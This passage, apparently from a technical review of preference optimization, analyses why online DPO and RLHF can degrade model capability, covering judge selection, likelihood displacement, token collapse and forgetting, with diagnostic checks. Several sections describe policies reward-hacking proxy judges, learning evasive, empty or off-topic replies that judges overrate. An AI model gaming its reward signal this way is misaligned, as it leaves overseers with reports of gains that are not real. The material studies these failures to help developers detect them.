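| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 0.789 ± 0.323; −12.35 ± 14.08 | 0.929 ± 0.020; +1.29 ± 0.82 | 0.773 ± 0.035; +1.20 ± 0.70 |
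| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 ± 0.028; +0.20 ± 0.12 | 0.925 ± 0.027; −1.56 ± 4.68 | 0.459 ± 0.258; −10.44 ± 17.88 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.609 ± 0.032; +1.18 ± 0.14 | 0.623 ± 0.013; +0.56 ± 0.68 | 0.426 ± 0.224; −9.44 ± 15.78 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 0.736 ± 0.029; +0.30 ± 0.56 | 0.703 ± 0.076; +1.30 ± 0.36 | 0.530 ± 0.031; −9.63 ± 17.11 |
| Beaver-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.863 ± 0.124; −1.25 ± 1.61 | – | – |
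| Beaver-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.602 ± 0.049; +0.02 ± 0.85 | – | – |
| Beaver-7B | Gemma-2B | 0.549 ± 0.199; −9.55 ± 15.90 | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.855 ± 0.029; +0.06 ± 0.24 | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 ± 0.012; +0.48 ± 0.30 | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 0.685 ± 0.022; +0.33 ± 0.10 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.547 ± 0.001; +0.09 ± 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.581 ± 0.027; −0.09 ± 0.27 |
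| GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.534 ± 0.013; +0.31 ± 0.05 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether a separate judge decided the win-rates, but it describes the same models as both annotators and evaluators in the GPT-5 runs on UltraFeedback. If the training judges also did the evaluating throughout, as seems likely, a win-rate of 0.979 from DeBERTa and one of 0.609 from Skywork are not directly comparable. The capability changes are easier to compare because every policy was scored on the same seven tests.

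### Is the weak judge the worst?

On harmlessness, DeBERTa produced the largest average loss for all three small policies. The evidence is clearest for Qwen3-1.7B because its seeds agree. None of three values can lie more than 1.155 standard deviations from their mean, so every seed must have won at least 96% of comparisons and lost between 3.6 and 7.1 points.

The pattern does not hold on the other data. On helpfulness, policies trained with DeBERTa won 89% to 96% of comparisons and gained accuracy in all three cases. On UltraFeedback, they also gained about a point each. The strong judge, Skywork, did worst there, and the three policies trained with it lost between 9.4 and 10.4 points on average.

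Harmlessness may have exposed DeBERTa's weakness as a judge because a response can win a harmlessness comparison by leaving things out. A refusal, a change of subject or an empty reply contains little that could harm anyone, whereas a response usually needs some content to win on helpfulness. A judge that overrates evasion would then train the policy not to answer. Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a developer could do so by counting evasive replies in each setting and checking whether the count rises before accuracy falls.

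The losses with Skywork are harder to explain by the judge's weaknesses. Its low RewardBench 2 score for precise instructions could matter because UltraFeedback consists of instructions, but nothing suggests that DeBERTa is better at judging them. A difference in lineage between judge and policy does not explain the losses either, since Qwen3-1.7B comes from the same Qwen3 family as the Skywork judge and lost about as much on average as Llama and Gemma did.

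No policy trained with a GPT-5 judge changed by more than half a point on average. On UltraFeedback, however, those runs also used a larger policy and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the rate used with open judges. Oh and colleagues chose the lower rate for stability, so it alone could explain why those policies did not collapse.

The harmlessness results allow a closer comparison, because GPT-5-mini and the open judges were used to train the same three small policies. The learning rate of the GPT-5-mini runs is unclear, however, because the paper's settings table lists only Qwen2.5-7B under the GPT-5 configuration. Skywork caused no capability loss in the harmlessness runs either, so even these results give no reason to prefer GPT-5-mini to a good open reward model for preserving capability.

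### What the standard deviations imply about single seeds

Six averages in the table show losses of 9 to 13 points, each with a standard deviation larger than the loss. Oh and colleagues attribute the high variance on harmlessness to collapse in individual seeds. They publish only means and standard deviations, but with three seeds these considerably narrow the range of possible individual results.

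Suppose two seeds share a value $a$ and the third has a lower value $b$. With mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$a = m + \frac{s}{\sqrt{3}}, \qquad b = m - \frac{2s}{\sqrt{3}}$$

For Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa on harmlessness, this calculation gives two seeds that lost about 2 points and one that lost about 30. For the win-rate, it gives two seeds at 0.96 and one at 0.29.

The win-rate result barely depends on the assumption that two seeds agree. Because no win-rate can exceed 1, the lowest seed's must have been 0.29, whatever the other two were. The reported standard deviation must divide by two for three seeds, because dividing by three would require a win-rate above 1. The accuracy result is nearly as firm. If no seed gained more than three points, the worst one lost between 28 and 31.

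Applying the formulas to all six averages gives these estimates:

| Data | Judge and policy | Change in two seeds | Change in the third | Win-rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | −2.3 | −30.0 | Two near 0.96, one at 0.29 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | −4.2 | −28.6 | Two near 0.98, one at 0.42 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver-7B, Gemma-2B | −0.4 | −27.9 | All between 0.32 and 0.78 |
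| UltraFeedback | Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.1 | −31.1 | Two near 0.61, one near 0.16 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | −0.3 | −27.7 | Two near 0.56, one near 0.17 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork, Gemma-2B | +0.2 | −29.4 | All between 0.49 and 0.57 |

These are inferences, not published measurements. They suggest that the average loss of about ten points combines small losses in most runs with a collapse in one run per group.

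The estimates also change the comparison between judges. They imply two collapsed runs out of 27 with DeBERTa, three out of 27 with Skywork, one out of nine with Beaver-7B and none out of 18 with the GPT-5 family. The difference between DeBERTa and Skywork is no evidence that either is safer. If GPT-5 judges caused collapse at the same rate as the open judges, 6 runs out of 63, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of seeing no collapse in 18 runs.

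For Llama and Gemma with DeBERTa, the simplest explanation is that the same seed had the low win-rate and lost nearly 30 points. The averages cannot prove this, since a different seed could have failed on each measure, but that would require two unrelated faults.

Oh and colleagues describe policies with win-rates often above 0.9 and accuracy losses of more than ten points, but no average in their harmlessness results shows both. The win-rate of 0.979 accompanies a loss of 5.33 points, and the losses above ten points accompany win-rates of 0.737 and 0.789. The DeBERTa results are therefore good evidence that a high win-rate can accompany a moderate loss, but much weaker evidence that it can accompany a collapse.

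Gemma-2B with Skywork on UltraFeedback may be a better example of a collapse that did not show up in the win-rate. The small spread in win-rate means that all three seeds fall between 0.49 and 0.57, so the seed that apparently lost 29 points still won about half its comparisons under a strong judge. A developer who saw this combination should also suspect an evaluation fault, such as a damaged checkpoint in one of the two tests.

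In the Skywork results, each of the three policies seems to have had one collapsed run on UltraFeedback, and all three used seeds 42, 43 and 44. If the same seed collapsed each time, prompt order or some other shared condition would be a plausible cause. If different seeds collapsed, the judge or the learning rate would be more likely. Oh and colleagues state that their code and checkpoints are public, so scoring the checkpoints would show which seeds collapsed.

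### What the collapsed policies wrote

Oh and colleagues print ten responses from a Llama-3.2-3B policy trained with DeBERTa, one of which is empty. When asked what naphthalene does, the policy wrote that an election had not been rigged. It answered a question about graffiti and cameras with a remark about throwing a baseball. When a user accepted the offer of a list of techniques, it responded with a question about a son's school.

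Most of the others are fluent English sentences that would suit some other conversation. This suggests that the policy could still write but had largely stopped using the prompt. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the failure, so the examples do not show how common it was or whether the policy's win-rate was high or low. If DeBERTa preferred such replies, its judgments hardly depended on the prompt; if it did not, the samples come from a run that had simply broken down.

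The run with Gemma-2B and Beaver-7B failed gradually. Oh and colleagues sampled 16 responses at each point:

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 | not given |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 | not given |
| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 | not given |
| 500 and later | 0.0 | 16 of 16 | above 0.70 |

At the start, empty replies were too rare to appear in the sample, so under the theory of Shang and colleagues, the judge's preference for them should have had little effect at that stage. But the policy could go from 200 characters to none gradually. Slightly shorter replies could be sampled from the beginning, and if the judge preferred them, each update would have made still shorter ones likely enough to be sampled. A judge's error on rare responses can therefore become important later in a run.

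The paper does not state whether this run used random or active selection. If it is one of the three random-selection runs in the results above, a developer who kept the run with the highest win-rate would have chosen the one that wrote nothing. Those three runs averaged 0.549, so with this one above 0.70, the other two averaged less than 0.48, and the reported spread rules out either of them matching it.

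### How to pick and stress-test a judge

Some of these failures are cheap to look for before training. A developer can take a few hundred ordinary prompts, sample the starting model's responses, and ask each candidate judge to compare them with deliberately bad alternatives:

| Alternative response | What a preference for it would reveal |
|---|---|
| An empty reply | The judge may reward silence, as Beaver-7B appears to have done |
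| A good response to a different prompt | The judge pays too little attention to the prompt |
| A polite refusal of a harmless request | The judge may reward evasion |
| The same response with one important fact changed | The judge gives the policy little reason to stay accurate |

Harmful prompts need separate treatment, because an empty reply may be better than the starting model's answer. For those prompts, it makes more sense to compare the empty reply with a clear, polite refusal. Even a small share of wrong verdicts deserves attention, since training pushes the policy toward replies that the judge wrongly prefers. The developer should read the wrong verdicts to see whether they share a pattern that a policy could learn.

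The next test is the judge's accuracy on pairs of answers sampled from the policy itself. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains why overall agreement with human scores can mislead. A judge may agree well because it recognizes which prompts usually get good answers, yet do poorly at choosing between two answers to the same prompt, which is the only ability online DPO uses. The study tested judges on choices among fixed samples and ran no training, but the argument applies directly to how DPO forms its pairs.

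People should therefore label pairs of responses that the starting model gave to the same prompt. With 400 such pairs, if the judge's accuracy is about 65%, the standard error is 2.4 points. That is precise enough to reject a judge near chance, but not to rank two judges that score 64% and 66%.

Best-of-n sampling can also test a judge without any training. The developer has the candidate judge pick the best of $n$ responses, has people or an outside judge rate its picks, and repeats this with larger $n$. If the ratings fall as $n$ grows, the judge already fails under mild optimization pressure. Passing the test is less informative. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of 3-billion-parameter reward model performed about equally in best-of-n. When the researchers used them to train a 1-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning, two of the three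 quickly led to reward hacking.

Each remaining judge needs a trial training run with the intended starting model. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several starting policies and found that the best one differed between policies, so a published trial on another model is only a rough guide. Each trial should run at least as long as the planned training, because a judge that gives better results than the others early on can give worse ones later. The trained model should then be tested on benchmarks and have its win-rate measured by an outside judge.

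Several seeds are necessary, but trial runs will rarely prove that a judge is safe, even though they can rule out a bad one. If one run in ten collapses, close to the rate inferred for the open judges above, three seeds will all look healthy about 73% of the time. Choosing between two judges by their collapse rates would take far more runs than most developers can afford.

A judge that agrees well with human labels at the start of training may become less accurate as the policy's writing changes. Online DPO collects new pairs during training but usually keeps the same judge. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh labels $k$ times, at evenly spaced distances from the starting policy. If their reinforcement-learning formula still held, the final gold score would rise by $\beta d \log k$. A cheaper precaution is to repeat the comparison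 with human labels on pairs from a mid-training checkpoint and stop training if the judge's accuracy has dropped.

Developers can also limit how long an exploitable judge influences training. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) post-trained a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion active per token. They placed most of the stages with checkable rewards, such as mathematics and coding, before the final stage, RLHF, where they considered reward hacking a real risk. RLHF raised the model's win-rate on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. On the three search benchmarks scored just before and after RLHF, accuracy changed by −0.1, −2.6 and 0.0 points.

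This is a rare measurement from a model well above 8 billion parameters, but it comes from one training sequence that used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Chang and colleagues caution that the order of the stages does not protect earlier gains, since every stage updates the same weights. They report no run with the RLHF stage at a different point in the sequence, so the model, the judge or the length of the final stage may explain the small losses better than the stage's position does.

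## Finding the cause of a fall in accuracy

A benchmark score can show that training damaged a model without showing how. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-tuning methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and had GPT-5.4-mini score the results on MT-Bench. Five methods changed each model's average by less than 0.3 points out of 10. The sixth, ORPO, lowered Llama-3.2-3B from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen3-4B from 7.35 to 5.41, but SmolLM3-3B only from 4.84 to 4.70.

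Llama's score fell in all eight categories, which fits several explanations. Knowing the training method doesn't identify the cause either, because ORPO was among the methods that preserved mathematics best in the SimPO experiments. The model's internal activations are also not enough on their own. After DPO, a simple classifier did worse at telling chosen from rejected responses using Llama's activations, yet Llama's MT-Bench score rose slightly.

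Four possible causes of a fall in accuracy need different fixes. The policy may exploit the judge's errors, training may shift probability to unintended text, updates may overwrite unrelated skills, or only the format of the answers may have changed. Several of these can happen in the same run.

### The policy exploits the judge's errors

All proxy judges make errors, but many errors do no harm. Suppose a judge's score for a response is its true quality plus an error, $s = q + e$, and let $\lambda = 1/\beta$ be the strength of optimization. For a single prompt, the formula for the optimal RLHF policy gives

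$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \mathrm{Cov}(q,s) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(q,e)$$

The average, variance and covariances are calculated over the responses the policy writes at that strength. If the judge scores every response too high by the same amount, Wahi's example of a harmless error, the last term is zero and quality rises as it would under a perfect judge. Errors unrelated to quality also leave that term at zero. Quality falls only if the judge overrates the worse responses so much that the last term outweighs the variance.

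The formula also works with correctness in place of quality. Accuracy on a prompt falls when, among the responses the policy currently writes, the judge gives wrong answers a higher average score than correct ones. A developer can check this directly:

1. Take questions with known answers and sample several responses to each from the policy.
2. Keep the questions that produced both correct and wrong answers.
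3. Ask the training judge to compare one of each.

If the judge picks the wrong answer more than half the time on questions that have a correct answer, training on its labels will tend to lower accuracy on those questions. A judge that usually picks the correct answer can still cause the fall, because preference data often contains few such questions, and a habit the judge rewards elsewhere, such as evasion, can carry over to them.

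The usual sign of exploitation is a win-rate that rises under the training judge and stays flat under outside judges. That gap does not prove that exploitation caused the loss of accuracy, because a system can exploit a judge without getting worse at its task. In one case that Wahi describes, a change to a system's prompt led it to adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of its explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects with the same precision as before.

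To test whether the judge's preferences caused the fall in accuracy, a developer can repeat the run with another judge while keeping the starting model, prompts, seeds and settings the same. The harmlessness runs by Oh and colleagues are close to this test. Qwen3-1.7B lost accuracy when DeBERTa was the judge but not when Skywork was, which suggests that DeBERTa's preferences contributed to the loss. But the policy trained with DeBERTa also had a much higher win-rate under its own judge, so it may have lost accuracy because it moved further from the reference policy. Comparing checkpoints at equal KL divergence from the reference policy would separate these explanations.

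### Probability moves to unintended text

Damage can also occur when every label is correct, because the DPO loss rewards only a difference. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a log-probability of −50. After training, the chosen response is at −60 and the rejected one at −90:

$$\Delta = (-60+50) - (-90+50) = -10 + 40 = 30$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.05, even though the chosen response has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely. The loss would be the same if training had instead raised the chosen response's log-probability to −20 and left the rejected response's at −50.

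The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so any probability these two responses lose must go to others. Their combined probability was less than $10^{-21}$ to begin with, so this transfer matters less than the same update's effect on the probabilities of many other responses.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. They consider it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To see where the probability goes, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

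| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly forms of "yes", and another form of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can teach it to answer "Yes". The model's output layer has a vector for each word, and Razin and colleagues show that another word's probability rises most when its vector points in the same direction as the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of the meaning they share, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

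For longer responses, similarity depends on the model's hidden states, the vectors that the output layer converts into a score for every possible next token. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses. The researchers measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

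Models were trained on five groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ordered from the lowest scores to the highest. In every model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more for groups with higher scores. The number of word changes needed to turn one response in a pair into the other did not predict the fall.

Displacement can cause training to do the opposite of what was intended. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. On more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other. The models had written these responses themselves, so sampling pairs from the starting model does not prevent displacement.

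The researchers also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting. A fall in the chosen log-probability alone therefore justifies further investigation but not stopping the run.

#### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where much of the probability goes when training pushes down a response that the model would rarely write. Consider one update that lowers the probability of a single token $r$. With step size $\eta$, the score of each token $i$ changes by

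$$\eta\,\pi_i \;\text{ for } i \ne r, \qquad \eta\,(\pi_r - 1) \;\text{ for } i = r$$

where $\pi_i$ is the token's current probability. The most likely token receives the largest increase. With four tokens and $\eta = 1$, the result depends heavily on which one training rejects:

| Token | Before | After rejecting D | After rejecting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20.0% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
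| C | 9.0% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Rejecting D, which started with a probability of only 1%, moves more than nine percentage points from B and C to A. Rejecting A instead spreads its probability over the others. Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why pairs sampled from the current policy tend to work better than pairs written by other models, whose text often has low probability under the policy. A real DPO update also raises the probability of the chosen response, so its net effect is more complicated.

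They tested the explanation on models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked a greedy text, made by taking the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response. During eight passes of DPO over fixed pairs, its log-probability rose from −113 to −63, while the other responses they tracked became less likely. The greedy text is not necessarily a good answer, and a model that puts more and more probability on its top tokens is more likely to repeat itself.

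*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern for DPO on programming data, while supervised fine-tuning kept the chosen responses' probability stable. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions of high curvature in the loss, where updates against rejected responses grow quickly.

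Removing those updates altogether could be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two parts of the DPO loss and suggests that learning from rejected responses may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning. This learning also limits how strongly training pushes the model towards the chosen responses early on.

The off-topic replies that Oh and colleagues collected from Llama-3.2-3B were varied and fluent, so squeezing is a poor explanation for them. Supervised fine-tuning could have contributed. Ren and Sutherland found that as fine-tuning proceeds, a model becomes steadily more likely to answer one training prompt with the response to another. Searching the fine-tuning data for the off-topic replies would be a quick test.

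### A shift in the hidden state that barely affects the loss

Probability can also move to a token that the starting model almost never uses. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of driving decisions, each with four responses ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. Their loss compared the responses' average log-probability per token and used no reference policy. After 504 steps, the model gave the best response the highest score in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 96% of its own samples were degenerate, and almost all of them repeated the meaningless token "textt".

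The same loss led to collapse in 14 of 17 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, within six times the original training budget. In 12 of them, a single token came to dominate the output. In the other two, most samples cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". Three models did not collapse, but the researchers tested only one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, up to six times the budget, and the other two up to three times. Llama-2 also collapsed when they updated all its weights instead of a small adapter, and when they trained it on UltraFeedback, which led it to repeat the ordinary token "Conf".

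Li and colleagues traced the collapse to the final hidden state. They ran the trained and starting models on the same rejected responses and split the change at each position $t$ into two parts:

$$h_t - h_t^{\text{start}} = \bar b + r_t$$

Here $\bar b$ is the average change over positions and responses, and $r_t$ is what remains at one position. The average change had almost the same direction for chosen and rejected responses, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.996 (1 means identical). In four collapsing runs, adding $\bar b$ alone to the starting model lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by about 15 to 65 per token, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A loss that depends on this difference therefore does little to stop the average change from growing.

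Four interventions tested whether the shift causes the collapse:

- **Separation.** Adding only $\bar b$ to the starting model's hidden states made the collapse token the most likely one at nearly every position. Adding only $r_t$ rarely did.
- **Injection.** When the researchers added the shift while an untrained base model was generating, the same token dominated on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same size had no such effect.
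- **Centering.** They subtracted the shift before calculating the loss on rejected responses, so that a larger shift no longer lowered those responses' scores. In the main Llama-2 setting, no dominant token formed. The shift kept most of its size but no longer pointed towards one token.
- **Removal.** Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the token scores of the collapsed model cut degenerate responses from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Suppressing only "textt" left 22% degenerate, because a different rare token replaced it.

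The removal test repaired the text but did not produce a useful model, because the policy had never learned to write answers in the required format.

#### Why textbook DPO stayed intact

The shift also appeared under ordinary DPO, but it stayed small and spread over many tokens. Li and colleagues attribute this to the margin each loss requires before its updates become negligible. They count an update as negligible once $\beta$ times the score difference reaches 5, when it has only about 1% of its initial weight. With scores averaged per token and $\beta = 0.12$, training continues until the chosen response leads by $5/0.12 \approx 42$ per token. Because DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, it needs a lead of only $5/(0.1 \times 182) \approx 0.3$ per token with $\beta = 0.1$ and an average of 182 tokens.

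These are results for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. The starting model ranked 60% of held-out pairs correctly, and Skywork-Reward-V2 decided the win-rates against it.

| Loss | Budget | Required lead per token | Pairs ranked correctly | Degenerate samples | Win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 68% | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference policy | 1× | 42 | 68% | 99% | 26% |
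| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 67% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights updated | 3× | 2.4 | 76% | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 63% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 64% | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference policy to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse, so the reference policy is not what protected DPO. DPO's protection may weaken when responses become very short, because the required lead per token grows as length shrinks. At $\beta = 0.1$, a ten-token response would need a lead of 5 per token. The study did not test this effect, but it could matter in online runs where responses get steadily shorter.

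In the third row, repetition counts flagged under 1% of SimPO's samples, but the outside reward model scored the starting model's text higher on 93% of prompts. The counts missed the problem because the samples had become strings of unrelated words, which don't repeat. A better check is to calculate the probability the starting model assigns to the new text.

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, the runs that ranked held-out pairs most accurately tended to have the lowest win-rates. The rank correlation was −0.78 with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge and −0.79 with ArmoRM. The choice of loss explains part of this correlation, since the DPO runs all had low ranking accuracy and high win-rates. But the pattern also appeared within a single recipe, SimPO starting from a public fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. When Li and colleagues tripled the budget, ranking accuracy rose from 67% to 75% and the win-rate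 fell from 63% to 34%.

The study did not measure benchmark accuracy, so it explains generation collapse better than it explains a fall in accuracy. The collapsed models were still very good at ranking responses, so an option-scored test might miss this failure. Oh and colleagues used option scoring in all seven of their tests, so the shift alone is unlikely to explain the losses of nearly 30 points that single seeds appear to have had in their experiments. Most of the study's collapse results also come from one seed per setting.

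To look for unintended movement of probability, a developer should log the log-probabilities of the chosen, rejected and greedy text separately. Measuring the shared shift, $\bar b$, requires only two checkpoints, and multiplying it by the output matrix shows which tokens it raises most. In seven of nine collapsing models, the token that eventually took over had already entered the top eight, in some cases 1,200 steps earlier. If subtracting the shift restores normal text, the shift was causing the failure.

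### Updates overwrite unrelated skills

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so an update that improves one can worsen another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even when the judge is sound and the preference pairs are well chosen.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts the fall in accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but lowered accuracy on the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reached similar performance on the new task with little loss on the benchmarks.

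The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while several measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. Developers can calculate it without knowing which skills are at risk.

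Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could matter: it trains on the policy's own responses, known as on-policy data, and it also learns from bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these with four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Learns from good responses only | Also learns from bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses from the current policy** | Little forgetting | Little forgetting |
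| **Responses from elsewhere** | More forgetting | More forgetting (SimPO) |

How much the model forgot depended on the source of the responses. In the image experiment, the researchers also constructed labels that solved the new task with the smallest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On-policy training therefore seems to help because it keeps the policy close to its starting point.

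Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They compared supervised fine-tuning on a 70-billion-parameter model's correct answers with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Each cell below gives the change in points on the training task, then the average change on the other tasks.

| Model | Training task | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
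|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | +25.2; −27.8 | +18.4; −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | +11.1; −38.5 | +14.6; +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown, an arithmetic game | +25.5; −36.4 | +60.4; +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | +24.2; −5.6 | +17.0; −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | +9.4; −14.6 | +8.4; −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | +10.4; −29.2 | +29.2; +0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Supervised fine-tuning on responses sampled once from the starting model did not prevent forgetting, but sampling new responses at the start of every pass over the data largely prevented it.

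The two studies disagree about KL divergence. Chen and colleagues report that it was not always linked with forgetting in their experiments. A developer can use KL divergence as a warning, but there is no general threshold below which a run is safe.

These findings apply only indirectly to preference optimization, because both studies rewarded correctness and used no preference judge. The Llama-3-8B-Instruct run that lost 18.9 points on GSM8K used responses sampled from the starting model, so forgetting is a plausible explanation. Online DPO samples from the current policy throughout, which should limit forgetting if the results carry over, but Oh and colleagues still saw large losses with it. Unlike a reward for correctness, a judge can favor a wrong answer, and one that keeps rewarding unusual text can lead the policy far from its starting point even when the policy generates every response.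 In an online run, it therefore makes sense to examine the judge before suspecting forgetting.

After forgetting, a model's responses typically remain fluent and relevant, and judges not used in training still rate them as better than before. The losses are concentrated on tasks unlike the training data. To distinguish forgetting from exploitation of the judge, a developer can train with different judges and plot each checkpoint's change in capability against its KL divergence from the starting model. If all the runs follow one curve, the loss is probably due to distance from the starting model. If policies trained with one judge lose more capability at the same distance, that judge's preferences matter too.

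A low score may also mean that the policy still has a skill but no longer uses it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining brought back abilities that seemed lost. A developer can add worked examples to the prompt and then, if accuracy stays low, retrain briefly on a few examples of the missing skill. As a control, the developer can train the starting model on the same examples. If the damaged policy recovers its old accuracy within a few steps, most of the ability was probably still there. InstructGPT's SQuADv2 score recovered when its RLHF updates included pretraining text, which is also consistent with forgetting, although that text may have restored the expected answer style instead.

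### The output format changes

A change in answer format and broken generation both lower accuracy on written answers while leaving option-scored accuracy steady. Rescoring the saved responses with a more tolerant extraction rule distinguishes the two, because accuracy recovers only if the responses still contain the correct answers.

### Signs, causes and next checks

The search for a cause can start with saved responses and training logs, which take the least work to check, then move to new evaluations, and to retraining only if the cause is still unclear. When there are several signs, the order in which they appeared can help identify the cause. For example, a checkpoint from before accuracy fell may already show unusual text or a growing gap between judges.

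| What the developer sees | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Written accuracy falls and option-scored accuracy holds | Changed format or broken generation | Read the responses, then rescore them with a more tolerant rule |
| The training judge reports a gain and outside judges do not | Exploitation of the judge's errors | Have the judge compare correct and wrong answers, then retrain with another judge |
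| Chosen log-probability falls, but samples and benchmarks look normal | Probably benign displacement | Log the greedy text's probability and keep testing capability |
| Behavior moves in the opposite direction from the chosen responses | Displacement caused by very similar pairs | Inspect the pairs with the highest CHES scores |
| Samples repeat one word, or the starting model finds them very unlikely | Probability has moved to unintended text | Measure the shared shift, list the tokens it raises, and subtract it |
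| Replies are fluent but answer some other question | A judge that ignores the prompt, or responses learned in fine-tuning | Show the judge mismatched replies and search the training data for them |
| Outside judges confirm the gain, but both kinds of accuracy fall on unrelated tasks | Forgetting | Plot the loss against KL divergence, then try worked examples and brief retraining |
| One seed collapses and the others do not | An unstable run, possibly made worse by the judge | Score that seed's checkpoints on every measure and find which one changed first |

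## Selecting which preference pairs to train on

Some preference pairs do more damage than others, so choosing them carefully might preserve accuracy. A developer can choose which pairs to send to the judge during online training, or which labelled pairs to keep from a fixed dataset. A selection method is only worthwhile if its pairs give better results than the same number drawn at random, because random selection takes almost no effort. Few methods have passed that test, and the evidence on capability comes from models of 9 billion parameters or fewer.

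### How active preference learning chooses pairs

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed APL to get more from a limited number of labels. In the version that Oh and colleagues tested, APL changes only the step of online DPO that chooses which pairs the judge will label. It makes that choice in two stages:

1. Estimate the policy's entropy on each prompt, and keep the prompts with the highest values.
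2. For every pair of responses to those prompts, calculate the gap between their implicit rewards, and keep the pairs with the largest gaps.

With $M$ responses per prompt, the two quantities are

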